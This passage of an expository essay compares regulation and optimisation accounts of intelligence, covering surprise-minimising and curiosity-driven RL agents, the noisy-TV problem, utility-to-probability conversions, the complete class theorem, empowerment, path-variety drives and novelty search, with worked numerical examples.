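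*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the failure in a maze where only the agent moved. The surprise minimiser learned to stand still, while a surprise maximiser found the exit. So the dark room problem does arise for agents whose only preference is for familiarity.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

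Several later methods combine the two drives. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), two policies take turns. One tries to leave the agent in surprising situations, and the other tries to recover from them. In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhao, Lin and colleagues trained one component to maximise surprise and another to minimise it, because a designer may not know in advance how disorderly the environment is.

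Both methods alternate on a fixed schedule, whereas Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. The agent learns which choice moves the entropy of its states further from that of random play. For example, if random play has an entropy of 10, minimising surprise might lower it to 6, a 40% change, while maximising might raise it to 11, a 10% change. The agent will then mostly minimise.

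This agent learned to seek surprise in the still maze and to avoid it in Tetris. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half of them, since each catch removes a source of disorder. In a small field, maximising and minimising surprise changed the entropy by similar amounts, and the agent settled on maximising it, which meant avoiding the butterflies. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game's own reward had about the same entropy as agents acting randomly, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

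The switching rule is itself a goal, which is to influence entropy as much as possible. These agents explore because their designers gave them this goal or a separate drive towards surprise, so they do not support the claim that avoiding surprise is enough.

### The noisy screen

Agents that seek novelty have the opposite weakness, because they can get stuck on things they will never learn to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents only for errors in predicting the results of their own actions. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games tested. The agents tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the familiar start of the game. But if an outcome is random, the prediction errors never go away, so the agent keeps being rewarded for them. When the researchers gave the agent control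 of a television in a maze, the irrelevant pictures held its attention and greatly slowed its learning.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured how noise affects exploration in a task where a car has to explore a valley. In one version, an extra action froze the car and produced a random observation. An agent that sought prediction errors covered 91% of the possible states without this action and only 13% with it. The effect was milder in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). A novelty seeker spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent pursuing goals, but noise reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-pursuing agent.

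Information gain avoids the trap because it leaves out uncertainty that no amount of learning could remove:

information gain = uncertainty about the next observation − average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew how the environment worked

Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 pictures at random. The next picture has 10 bits of uncertainty, and all 10 would remain for someone who knew exactly how the screen worked, so the information gain from watching is zero. A nearby lever either always opens a hatch or never does, and the agent considers these equally likely. The result of the first pull has 1 bit of uncertainty, none of which would remain for someone who knew how the lever worked, so the gain is 1 bit. An agent that seeks surprise watches the screen indefinitely, while one that seeks information pulls the lever once and moves on. Seeking information gain would also make the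 second agent leave a dark room.

In practice, an agent has to distinguish reducible uncertainty from irreducible uncertainty. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) subtracts an estimate of the irreducible part from the prediction error, because nobody had solved the problem of measuring the reducible part directly in complex data. Hou and colleagues reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it cannot keep doing for long with random noise. In the valley, their agent's coverage fell only from 77% to 67%. Van de Cruys and colleagues had also mentioned falling prediction error as a reason to prefer rich environments to dark rooms.

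Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use a single reward, called PRIME, to drive both exploration and a preference for predictability. The reward is an estimate of information gain minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. The agent explores while there is something to learn. After that, only the penalty is left, so the agent prefers predictable results. They compared PRIME with SMiRL and two novelty seekers in small versions of the butterfly field and the maze. One novelty seeker, "disagreement", rewards differences between the predictions of several models. The other, random network distillation (RND), rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network.

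| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

PRIME did well in both places, but so did RND, which has no term for avoiding surprise, so these results don't show that an agent needs PRIME's combination. PRIME also adds the penalty to the standard formula for expected free energy, so its avoidance of surprise is partly built in. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 0.04. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this decline, because an agent that has learned the maze gets no more information from visiting the exit.

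Even an agent that seeks information perfectly needs a way to decide what is worth knowing. It could spend its life memorising banknote serial numbers, all of which it can learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity" and borrows a 1966 example in which losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, so news of either carries the same amount of information. An agent needs a standard other than information to care more about the money. Active inference provides one through the preference distribution, and reinforcement learning does so through the reward.

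## Are the two accounts the same theory in different notation?

### Turning utilities into probabilities

A preference distribution and a utility function do much the same job, and a short formula converts one into the other. It gives each outcome x a probability that grows exponentially with its utility u(x):

P(x) = e^(u(x)) / Z

P gives each outcome x the probability e^(u(x))/Z, where u(x) is the outcome's utility and Z is the sum of e^(u(x)) over all outcomes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of x under P is then ln Z − u(x). Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the plan with the lowest average surprisal is the plan with the highest average utility.

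Suppose an animal gives being fed a utility of 2 and being hungry a utility of 0. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with surprisals of 0.13 and 2.13 nats. If hunting brings food 70% of the time, it has an average utility of 1.4 and an average surprisal of 0.73. If foraging brings food half the time, its averages are 1.0 and 1.13. Hunting therefore has higher utility and lower surprisal, each by 0.4. P is not a forecast here, because the animal may know that it usually goes hungry.

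The conversion can turn one set of preferences into many different probability distributions. Doubling every utility, for example, changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02 but leaves the animal's choices the same. These differences don't matter when the agent's score depends only on surprisal, but they do once the score includes another term.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) expresses the same equivalence in terms of codes. An efficient code for P gives probable outcomes short descriptions, and the length of each description in bits is the outcome's surprisal. If P gives houses a high probability, builders who turn a pile of lumber into a house shorten the description of the site. The average length equals the entropy of the actual outcomes plus their KL divergence from P. Wentworth therefore splits any utility maximiser's task into making the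 world more predictable and making it look like a particular model.

The split is exact, but a maximiser need not reduce both parts. An animal that does nothing may be certain to go hungry. If hunting raises the entropy of the outcome from 0 to 0.61 nats but lowers the divergence from P from 2.13 to 0.12, the animal is better off even though the outcome is less predictable. In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity adds that even when optimisation does narrow the possibilities, it may do so very slightly. If someone likes three quarters of the possible states of a 100-bit world, getting what they want only reduces the uncertainty to 99.58 bits.

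Objectives with no maximum are harder to convert. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and there is no limit to their number, the sum Z is infinite and P doesn't exist. Wentworth leaves the probabilities unnormalised and compares only the differences between description lengths, which still ranks the outcomes correctly. But an unnormalised P is not a probability distribution, so nobody could expect to observe paperclips in those proportions. For a preference distribution to exist over infinitely many outcomes, only finitely many can have a utility above any given level. Nearly all outcomes must then be very bad, which is a little like having viability bounds. A utility function has no such restriction, so an objective that is open-ended in this sense fits the optimisation account more naturally.

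### Planning as a problem of inference

Engineers have used the equivalence to solve planning problems with statistical methods, an approach called control as inference. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, trace it to work that replaced reward with an imaginary signal, which is more likely to appear after better outcomes. For the earlier agent, an apple has a utility of 1, a banana 0.7 and chocolate 0, so the signal always follows an apple, follows a banana 70% of the time and never follows chocolate. A guaranteed banana produces the signal with probability 0.7, and a coin toss between the apple and the chocolate produces it with probability 0.5. The method assumes that the signal has appeared and calculates how likely each plan is to have led to it. If the two plans were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent chose the banana is 58%.

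Friston, Adams and Montague go further and replace the reward with the agent's prior beliefs about what it will do. The agent expects to move through states that would have earned high reward, and its actions make this expectation come true. The three argue that this avoids a circularity in the optimisation account, which defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. Slower processes, including natural selection, shape the prior beliefs instead. This helps explain where goals come from, but natural selection could shape a reward function in the same way, so it is not a reason to write goals as probabilities.

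### Why behaviour doesn't reveal beliefs and values separately

The formula for P takes the agent's utilities as known. An observer who sees only what the agent does has to work out both its utilities and its beliefs, and usually more than one combination fits. The relevant result is the complete class theorem, which grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. According to the theorem, every admissible decision rule is the best rule for an agent with some set of prior probabilities. A rule is admissible if no other available rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one.

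Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* gives an example with two possible worlds. A cautious action is worth 2 in both. One bold action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and another is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither bold action beats the cautious one in both worlds, but choosing between them by coin toss is worth 5.5 on average in each. The cautious action is therefore inadmissible, and it is not the best choice under any prior. The coin toss is admissible, and it is a best choice for someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely.

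The general proof plots each rule as a point, with one axis for the rule's value in each world. Because agents can randomise, the points fill a shape with no dents. At an admissible point, a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the tilt of that surface gives the prior probabilities. Often many surfaces fit, so the same rule is compatible with many priors. For example, an agent that always picks the action worth 10 in the first world may assign that world any probability from 0.5 to 1.

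The values are no easier to identify. Suppose a farmer who moves a herd uphill saves 9 units of value in a flood year and loses 1 in a dry year. If the farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.2, the expected saving is 1.8 and the expected loss is 0.8, so the farmer moves the herd. A second farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.5, but values everything in flood years at 0.4 times the first farmer's figure and everything in dry years at 1.6 times. This farmer's expected saving and loss are also 1.8 and 0.8, and the two farmers agree on every other decision that depends on flooding. Their responses to weather forecasts would not reveal the difference, because the same evidence changes the ratio of expected saving to expected loss by the same factor for both. Their bets would not reveal it either, if money could also be worth different amounts in the two kinds of year.

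Active inference uses this freedom to write values as probabilities too. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the complete class theorem to a class of neural networks that minimise a cost function. It concludes that some generative model always exists under which that cost is variational free energy, so the networks implicitly perform active inference. This conclusion is limited because an observer chooses the model to fit the behaviour. Clifton and a co-author argue that theorems of this kind show that behaviour can be modelled as if it were Bayesian, but don't show what procedure an agent uses to decide.

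It also has conditions. Demski's version assumes finitely many worlds and actions, and agents that can randomise. For larger problems, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, require the set of randomised rules to be compact, meaning roughly that rules in the set can't approach a limit outside it. The average loss must also be lower semicontinuous, so it never jumps upwards at such a limit. An admissible rule is then either the best rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. Wald's original proof needed more than this. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that he assumed a strong form of continuity.

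The prior may also be absurd. Forecasting a 0% chance of heads on every toss is admissible under squared error, because no other forecast does as well with a coin that always lands tails. This forecast is optimal only under a prior that assigns tails a probability of 1.

Some sensible-looking behaviour is inadmissible. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of a rule that forecasts a coin toss from the proportion of heads so far. After three heads in three tosses, the rule gives tails a probability of zero, so under logarithmic scoring the penalty is infinite if the next toss is tails. Adding half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the count gives heads a probability of 0.875, and does better on average for every coin that can land either way. The theorem is therefore not trivial, but it doesn't apply to an animal that makes avoidable mistakes, as most animals probably do.

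### When active inference maximises reward

So far the regulator has minimised only its average surprisal under P. An active inference agent minimises expected free energy, which also includes a term that favours information gain, and this term can change the agent's choices. If the agent will observe the resulting state directly, the expected free energy of a plan is the average surprisal of its outcomes minus their entropy. This equals the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred distributions over outcomes.

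The hungry animal can choose between guaranteed food and a gamble that gives food with probability 0.88. The guarantee scores 0.13 because it rules out hunger, while P gives hunger a 12% probability. The gamble scores zero because it matches P exactly. Lower scores are better, so the animal takes the gamble, accepting a 12% chance of hunger and getting nothing in return. This violates the independence axiom, under which a gamble between food and hunger can never be better than guaranteed food, so no utility function over those two outcomes can describe the animal's choice.

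*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows when such differences disappear. It multiplies each reward by a number β before converting it into a probability. With β at 2, being fed has a preference probability of 0.98. The guarantee then scores 0.02 and the gamble 0.13, so the animal takes the guarantee. As β grows without limit, the preference distribution concentrates entirely on the best outcomes, and minimising expected free energy always picks a plan with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states.

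The proof assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and which states bring reward, and that its inferences are exact. To maximise reward more than one step ahead, the agent also needs the recursive form of planning described earlier. Even then, the two theories agree only in the limit where the spread of the preference distribution shrinks to zero. In that limit, the agent no longer has the graded tolerance for a range of states that made active inference look like regulation.

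In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) prove, without needing this limit, that expected free energy is a convex function of how often an agent visits each state, meaning that its graph has no dips other than its lowest point. Minimising such a function is a convex Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, expected total reward must depend linearly on visits, so an agent that spends twice as much time in a state gets twice as much reward there. The preference and ambiguity terms of expected free energy are also linear, and the only non-linear part is an entropy term that favours spreading visits over many states.

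Because of the non-linear term, a state has no fixed value. Suppose an agent likes two rooms equally but plans to spend 90% of its time in the left one. The entropy term then adds a reward of 0.11 for being in the left room and 2.30 for the right. The advantage reverses if the agent moves to the right room permanently, and disappears only if it splits its time evenly between the two. This term has the opposite sign to the reward in SMiRL, which favoured familiar states.

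Milosevic and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm that repeatedly calculates these rewards for the current policy, then improves the policy a little with a standard reinforcement learning method. The policy's distance from the best possible score shrinks at least in proportion to the number of rounds. This guarantee holds when the model of the world is fixed and the policy responds to the agent's current state, rather than being a fixed sequence of actions. For an agent that also relearns its model from the experience its policy produces, they prove, under a smoothness assumption, that there is a policy that another round of relearning and improvement would not change. They do not prove that the agent will reach this policy or that the policy is stable.

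### Where the translation fails

Active inference is therefore closely related to reinforcement learning, but it does not fit Sutton's original hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the total reward received from the world. The clearest reason is that its objective includes information gain, which depends on what the agent believes.

The animal at the fork can look at a light to find out which arm has the food. If it thinks the two arms equally likely, looking gives it 0.69 nats of information. If it is already 90% sure, looking gives it 0.33 nats, and if it is certain, none. A reward for looking that depends only on where the food is can't reproduce this information bonus. An animal that is certain the food is on the left gains no information by looking, so the reward must be zero when the food is on the left, and likewise when it is on the right. The reward is then also zero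 for the animal that thinks the arms equally likely, whose bonus should be 0.69.

Wei makes the same point more generally. The expected value of an ordinary reward is linear in the agent's belief, whereas information gain is nonlinear and highest when the agent is unsure. One can still call information gain a reward if beliefs count as states, and Wei rewrites active inference as a decision process of this kind. Whether the translation succeeds depends on how much a defender of the optimisation account may count as an outcome. If "being less uncertain" qualifies, the account covers almost everything, which is the kind of enlargement Glukhov objected to.

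The difference also affects how agents behave. An agent rewarded only for food stops looking at the light once more information can't improve its choice, but Wei warns that an agent with a separate bonus for information may keep gathering it when it could be collecting reward.

### Is utility just expectation?

In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue that any theory based only on prediction error and uncertainty still needs an independent notion of utility. They mainly dispute Friston's 2010 suggestion that valuable states are simply the ones an organism expects to occupy.

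Hemmatian and colleagues give the example of a routine cancer test. Most people who take it do not have cancer, so a negative result is expected. Designers still accept many false alarms to avoid missing a single case, because a false alarm leads to another test and a missed cancer may lead to death. The severity of the rare outcome outweighs its low probability. Hemmatian and colleagues also mention people who died for political causes, acting on their goals even though they knew they had almost no chance of success.

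A defender could say that evolution has made us "expect" health or victory in some special sense. Hemmatian and colleagues reply, much as Sun and Firestone did, that this sense of "expect" is too broad to test. They also consider the proposal that reward is information gain. But people sometimes discard or avoid information. They actively forget things that are unpleasant to remember, and someone who sees the outline of a large animal at night, which may be a deer or a leopard, usually keeps away instead of going to find out.

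Their best example is a choice between a decent, familiar restaurant and a new one that is equally likely to be great or terrible. Reducing uncertainty favours the new restaurant, while avoiding prediction errors favours the familiar one. Neither aim determines which should take priority, but a preference distribution can. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a great meal, 0.4 to a decent one and 0.1 to a terrible one, the new restaurant scores −0.80, including its information gain, and the familiar one scores −0.92, so the agent chooses the new one. If it instead assigns 0.55 to the great meal and 0.05 to the terrible one, the new restaurant's score falls to −1.10 and the agent chooses the familiar one.

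The agent's forecasts are identical in the two cases, so the preferences alone changed its decision. Hemmatian and colleagues accept models that include a separate preference distribution and criticise only theories that try to do without one. Their argument succeeds against those theories. It doesn't refute the translation, but it shows that the translation still contains utility, relabelled as preference probability. A missed cancer that is 10 units worse than a correct result gets a preference probability about 22,000 times smaller because of how bad the outcome is, not how often it happens.

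One proposed formula takes the expected utility of an action compared with the status quo and subtracts a penalty for how far the action shifts the probabilities of outcomes. Researchers would estimate a weight for each of these two terms separately in each situation. The estimates could show where information matters for its own sake, but a formula whose weights can change with every situation could also fit almost any result.

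### Charging for information

A different way to join the two theories starts from limits on computation. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed in 2013 that an agent with limited resources maximises its expected utility minus the cost of the information it has to process:

average of U − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is how the agent would choose without thinking, p is how it chooses after thinking, and the KL divergence measures how much thinking changed its behaviour. A large β means the penalty for this change is small. The expression has the form of free energy in physics, which combines energy with entropy multiplied by temperature. The best policy multiplies each option's probability under p₀ by e^(βU) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

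Suppose an animal chooses between two berries with utilities of 2 and 0, picks either with equal probability if it doesn't think, and has a β of 1. Without thinking, it scores 1. If it always picks the better berry, it gets a utility of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69 for thinking, for a score of 1.31. Its best policy is to pick the better berry 88% of the time, which lowers the penalty to 0.33 and raises the score to 1.43.

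This is the same 88% as before because, when the default is to treat all options alike, Ortega and Braun's formula and the KL divergence from a preference distribution differ only by a constant and a change of sign. An agent that settles for 88% may therefore prefer a spread of outcomes, or it may want the best outcome every time but find that the necessary precision takes too much effort. The two accounts predict different results if the experimenter gives the animal more time or makes the berries easier to tell apart. An animal that is saving effort should then do better than 88%, while one that prefers the spread should stay at 88%.

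Related work reaches similar formulas from different starting points. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) treat bounded rationality as approximate inference, and derive from this the rule that agents choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) weighs the expected utility of a prediction rule against the information the rule uses. It proves that the highest attainable utility never falls as the limit on information rises, and that each extra bit adds no more utility than the one before.

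The information terms in Ortega and Braun's formula and in expected free energy measure different quantities. The first penalises an agent for departing from its default behaviour, while the second rewards it for learning about the world. An agent's objective could reasonably include both.

### What a cue is worth to a lineage

Maximising and predicting can coincide in evolution without anyone choosing the formula. Suppose a species has breeding seasons that are wet or dry with equal probability. Each parent has four offspring, each suited to either wet or dry seasons, and only those that match the season survive.

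A parent that makes all its offspring the same type averages two survivors, but its lineage dies out the first time the season is wrong. A parent that makes two of each type has exactly two survivors every time, so its lineage doubles each generation, a growth rate of 1 bit. If a perfect cue, such as the temperature in early spring, shows which season is coming, the parent can make all four offspring the right type. The lineage then quadruples each generation, a growth rate of 2 bits, so the cue's 1 bit of information adds exactly 1 bit of growth.

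The match is just as exact for an unreliable cue. A cue that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits. A lineage does best by making 90% of its offspring the type that the cue indicates. It then averages 3.6 survivors per parent when the cue is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so its long-run growth is 1.53 bits per generation.

This works because the share of offspring suited to a season acts as a probability forecast. If a share f of a parent's four offspring are suited to a season, the lineage grows by log₂(4f) bits when that season comes. This equals 2 bits minus the season's surprisal under the forecast, so the lineage with the lowest average surprisal grows fastest. Parents need not know anything about probabilities, because selection removes the lineages whose proportions are wrong.

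The example fits the optimisation account because its objective, growth, has no upper target. But to grow, the lineage has to do exactly what the regulation account describes. Selection favours long-run growth, which can differ from the average number of survivors per season. If wet seasons came 80% of the time, making every offspring the wet type would give 3.2 survivors on average, against 2.72 for an 80/20 split, but the lineage would go extinct in the first dry season. Long-run growth depends instead on the average logarithm of the number of survivors, and the logarithm connects it to surprisal.

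The exact equality holds only if mismatched offspring always die. If half of them survived, splitting the offspring evenly would give three survivors each time, or 1.58 bits of growth, and a perfect cue would add only 0.42 bits. In general, a cue can add no more to growth than the information it carries. A cue about something that makes no difference to survival adds nothing to growth, but expected free energy would still count all the information an agent gained from it.

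## Can either account explain thinking that has no end point?

People who are warm, fed and safe sometimes spend the evening on a puzzle about prime numbers. This is hard to explain on the regulation account, because these people have little left to correct. The optimisation account can easily describe an agent that never stops, but it is harder to explain on that account why a mathematician would stop studying primes and take up knots, because an agent with a fixed objective seems to have no reason to adopt a new one.

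Defenders of the optimisation account usually reply that the mathematician kept the same goal and changed only the plan. If the objective was always understanding, and studying primes no longer provided much of it, studying knots was a better way to get more. This reply is reasonable if someone names the objective beforehand. But if the objective is defined as whatever makes the switch an improvement, Glukhov's complaint about rewards that grow to fit the behaviour applies again.

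### Regulating further ahead

Defenders of the regulation account can start from allostasis, which acts on predicted needs as well as present ones. The further ahead an animal looks, the less often all of these needs are met. Suppose a harvest has a 5% chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is 40% over ten years and 92% over 50. A farmer who plans for 50 years therefore has reason to build a granary, keep records and learn the arithmetic for both, even after an excellent harvest.

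Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy make a similar argument in the essay that gave the example of the fish on dry land. They argue that cognition begins when an agent can detach itself from the present and work out what would happen if it acted differently. Such an agent has far more to think about than its current bodily state, such as its blood sugar.

This explains calendars and accounting better than it explains pure mathematics. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that he had never done anything useful and did not expect his discoveries to make any difference to the world's comfort. A defender could say that mathematical skill prepares people for problems nobody can foresee. But almost any pastime trains some skill, so this reply explains little without a further prediction. That prediction might be that people lose interest in a problem when they become convinced that neither the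 answer nor the practice will ever help anyone, though Hardy's career is some evidence against it.

### From cells to larger goals

The biologist Michael Levin proposes a different way for regulation to grow. A single cell regulates small, local quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical inside it. When cells share electrical and chemical signals, Levin argues, they can jointly regulate something much larger, such as the shape of a limb. He measures an agent by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. On this view, people's ability to pursue long-term projects evolved from the ability of cells to keep such quantities near a set point.

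A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. In 2017, Durant, Levin and colleagues temporarily blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells in such pieces exchange signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, and most of the others looked normal. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. The treatment had apparently changed something that the tissue used as a target, without changing the worms' genes or, in those that looked normal, their visible anatomy.

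The experiment supports the idea that groups of cells have set points for anatomy, and that these can change. It doesn't help much with thinking that has no end point, because regeneration stops when the body has the right parts. Levin's proposal may explain how a body came to have goals bigger than a cell's, but those goals are still set points, so something else has to explain why a person who reaches one goal looks for another.

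### Satisfaction that fades

Thinking may have no end point because the standard of success moves. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) simulated reinforcement learners whose reward depended partly on the task and partly on how the result compared with expectations and other standards. These agents were less happy than agents rewarded only for the task, but they learned faster.

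Suppose, for example, that an animal's reward is the food it finds plus the amount by which the food exceeds what it expected. A patch of berries always yields 5 units. On the first visit the animal expects nothing, so its reward is 10. If its expectation then moves halfway towards the true yield after every visit, the next three rewards fall to 7.5, 6.25 and about 5.6. Unvisited patches become more attractive by comparison, so the animal is more likely to discover one that yields 8, but also more likely to leave a patch that is already the best in the valley.

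The result favours the optimisation account a little. The formula for reward stays the same while what satisfies the agent keeps changing, so a fixed objective can produce shifting targets. A regulator corrects a surplus as well as a shortfall, whereas this agent is rewarded for exceeding its expectation, even though that expectation resembles a moving set point. Dubey and colleagues show that fading satisfaction can be useful, not that it evolved for that purpose. Fading satisfaction also explains the desire for more berries much better than it explains curiosity about why berries are red.

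### Drives with no set point

Researchers have proposed several drives that need neither a set point nor a reward from outside. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what it will observe:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between actions and later observations

The environment fixes how actions lead to observations, and the maximum is over the ways the agent could choose its actions. At a crossroads where four moves reliably lead to four different places, a robot has 2 bits of empowerment. In a corridor with two ways to go, it has 1 bit. In a room where the result is random and doesn't depend on which move it makes, it has none, however varied its observations are. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore goes where many outcomes are possible and it can control which one happens.

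Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, drop the requirement of control. They propose that animals try to keep the variety of their future paths as large as possible, and that food is only a means of continuing to move. Their agent maximises the expected value of:

Σ γ^t × [α × H(action, given the state) + β × H(next state, given the state and action)]

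Here H is entropy, α and β are weights, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A dead agent can do only one thing, so every step after death contributes zero. If α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, an agent that chooses at random among four actions once and then dies gets 2 bits. An agent that chooses at random between two actions at every step for ever gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 bits. The agent therefore prefers to survive, even without a reward for surviving.

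Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with four rooms and food in each. Their path-seeking agent roamed through all the rooms when it had energy to spare and went straight to the food when its energy was nearly gone. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers made it act at random often enough that it lived about as long as the path-seeking agent. An agent that always moved at random starved before it had seen much. In another test, a simulated mouse had to lure a cat away from the food by running round an obstacle. The path-seeking mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

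These simulations show that survival and apparent purpose can follow from a preference for variety. They are weaker evidence about animals, because an agent rewarded for variety was always likely to behave more variably than one rewarded for food. The theory also has a version of the noisy screen. If β is above zero, the agent values unpredictable results, and in one simulation it was drawn to a room where its moves had random effects. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time in that room because they could not reliably get food there.

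Learning progress, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began to develop in the early 1990s, rewards an agent for getting better at predicting. Suppose a student's average surprisal is 0.1 bits per question on multiplication tables, 3.32 bits per digit on random digits and 2.5 bits per step on geometry proofs. After an hour's study of each, the first two figures are unchanged and the third has fallen to 1.8, so only geometry was rewarding. When the student's progress in geometry slows, another subject will become more attractive, and a subject can be rewarding without satisfying a bodily need.

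Of these drives, learning progress seems closest to what mathematicians do. Someone who spends seven years on one theorem gives up many other paths, so path variety explains that choice poorly. Empowerment explains it only slightly better, unless the theorem is likely to give its discoverer new powers. Learning progress can explain both the years of work and the change of subject afterwards, but it also predicts that people will abandon a problem after a long time without progress, and some do not.

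### Variety under constraints

Active inference, empowerment and path variety may all be versions of one idea. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that each of them tells an agent to keep something as varied as possible, subject to a constraint. Empowerment is the easiest case, because one can write the mutual information between actions A and observations O as a difference:

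I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O given A)

The first term favours varied observations, and the second penalises observations that the agent's actions do not determine. At the crossroads, the four destinations have an entropy of 2 bits, none of which remains once the move is known. In the room with random results, the observations may also have 2 bits of entropy, but all of it remains even when the move is known.

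Active inference fits too, because expected free energy already favours spreading visits over many states. Kiefer treats the agent's model, which includes its preferences, as the constraint on that spread.

Path variety is harder to fit in because its formula has no constraint, but Kiefer finds one in the treatment of death. The simulations give a dead agent zero entropy for ever, but a real body decays and its molecules scatter, which raises the entropy of the whole system. An agent that valued every kind of entropy would have no reason to avoid dying. The simulated agent avoids death only because its designers separate its actions from everything else and count only the variety it produces. Kiefer regards this separation as a hidden requirement that the agent go on existing.

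This argument is right about the simulations, but the hidden requirement is mild, since any model of an agent has to distinguish what the agent does from what merely happens. The more important disagreement is about behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent minimising expected free energy behaved much less variably than theirs, and proved that its best policy is deterministic. Kiefer answers that a fuller version of active inference also spreads its choices over many plans. He adds that the tests let the agents see the whole state of their world, so the part of expected free energy that deals with ambiguous observations had no effect.

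Kiefer's view, if right, doesn't clearly favour either account. Maximising entropy is optimisation, and it has no stopping point while the agent can still act. The constraints look like the bounds of the regulation account. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also from 2025, Kiefer presents the idea as an alternative to reward maximisation, but describes the constraints as playing a "reward-like role". A supporter of the optimisation account could accept nearly all of this and call the entropy and the constraints together an objective.

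An empowered robot makes the result of each move more certain while widening the range of possible moves. This counts against a simple version of the regulation account, in which intelligence only ever reduces uncertainty. Kiefer also notes that an agent stops keeping its options open when it commits to a particular goal. The constraints are therefore the main explanation for why anyone would choose mathematics over some other way of varying what they do.

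### Searching without an objective

Both accounts assume that an agent gets where it does by pursuing a reward or a preferred state. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley question this assumption in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They argue that the steps needed to reach an ambitious goal often look like moves away from it, so a search that rewards visible progress will discard them. Escaping a finger trap is similar, because the woven tube tightens when the fingers pull outwards and they must first push further in.

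They tested this by evolving small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. In the standard method, a network was more likely to reproduce if its robot finished close to the exit. In novelty search, their alternative, it was more likely to reproduce if its robot finished far from where other robots had. The program kept an archive of unusual finishing points and scored each new one by its average distance from its nearest neighbours. If many robots have already stopped in a dead end just short of the exit, another one there scores high under the standard method but low under novelty search.

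Each method had 40 runs in each maze, and a third method picked parents at random.

| Runs that reached the exit | Novelty search | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the exit needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, where the robot first had to move well away from the exit, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. Other researchers have found much the same. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved similar medium and hard mazes in 49 and 48 of 50 runs. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), rewarding closeness never solved either of two harder mazes in 50 runs each, while novelty search solved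 the more difficult one in 14.

Novelty search depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in two. Novelty search also depended on how the program measured difference. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the exit, so that two robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the original hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A person who explores without a goal similarly needs a world, or some background knowledge, that makes most new things worth finding.

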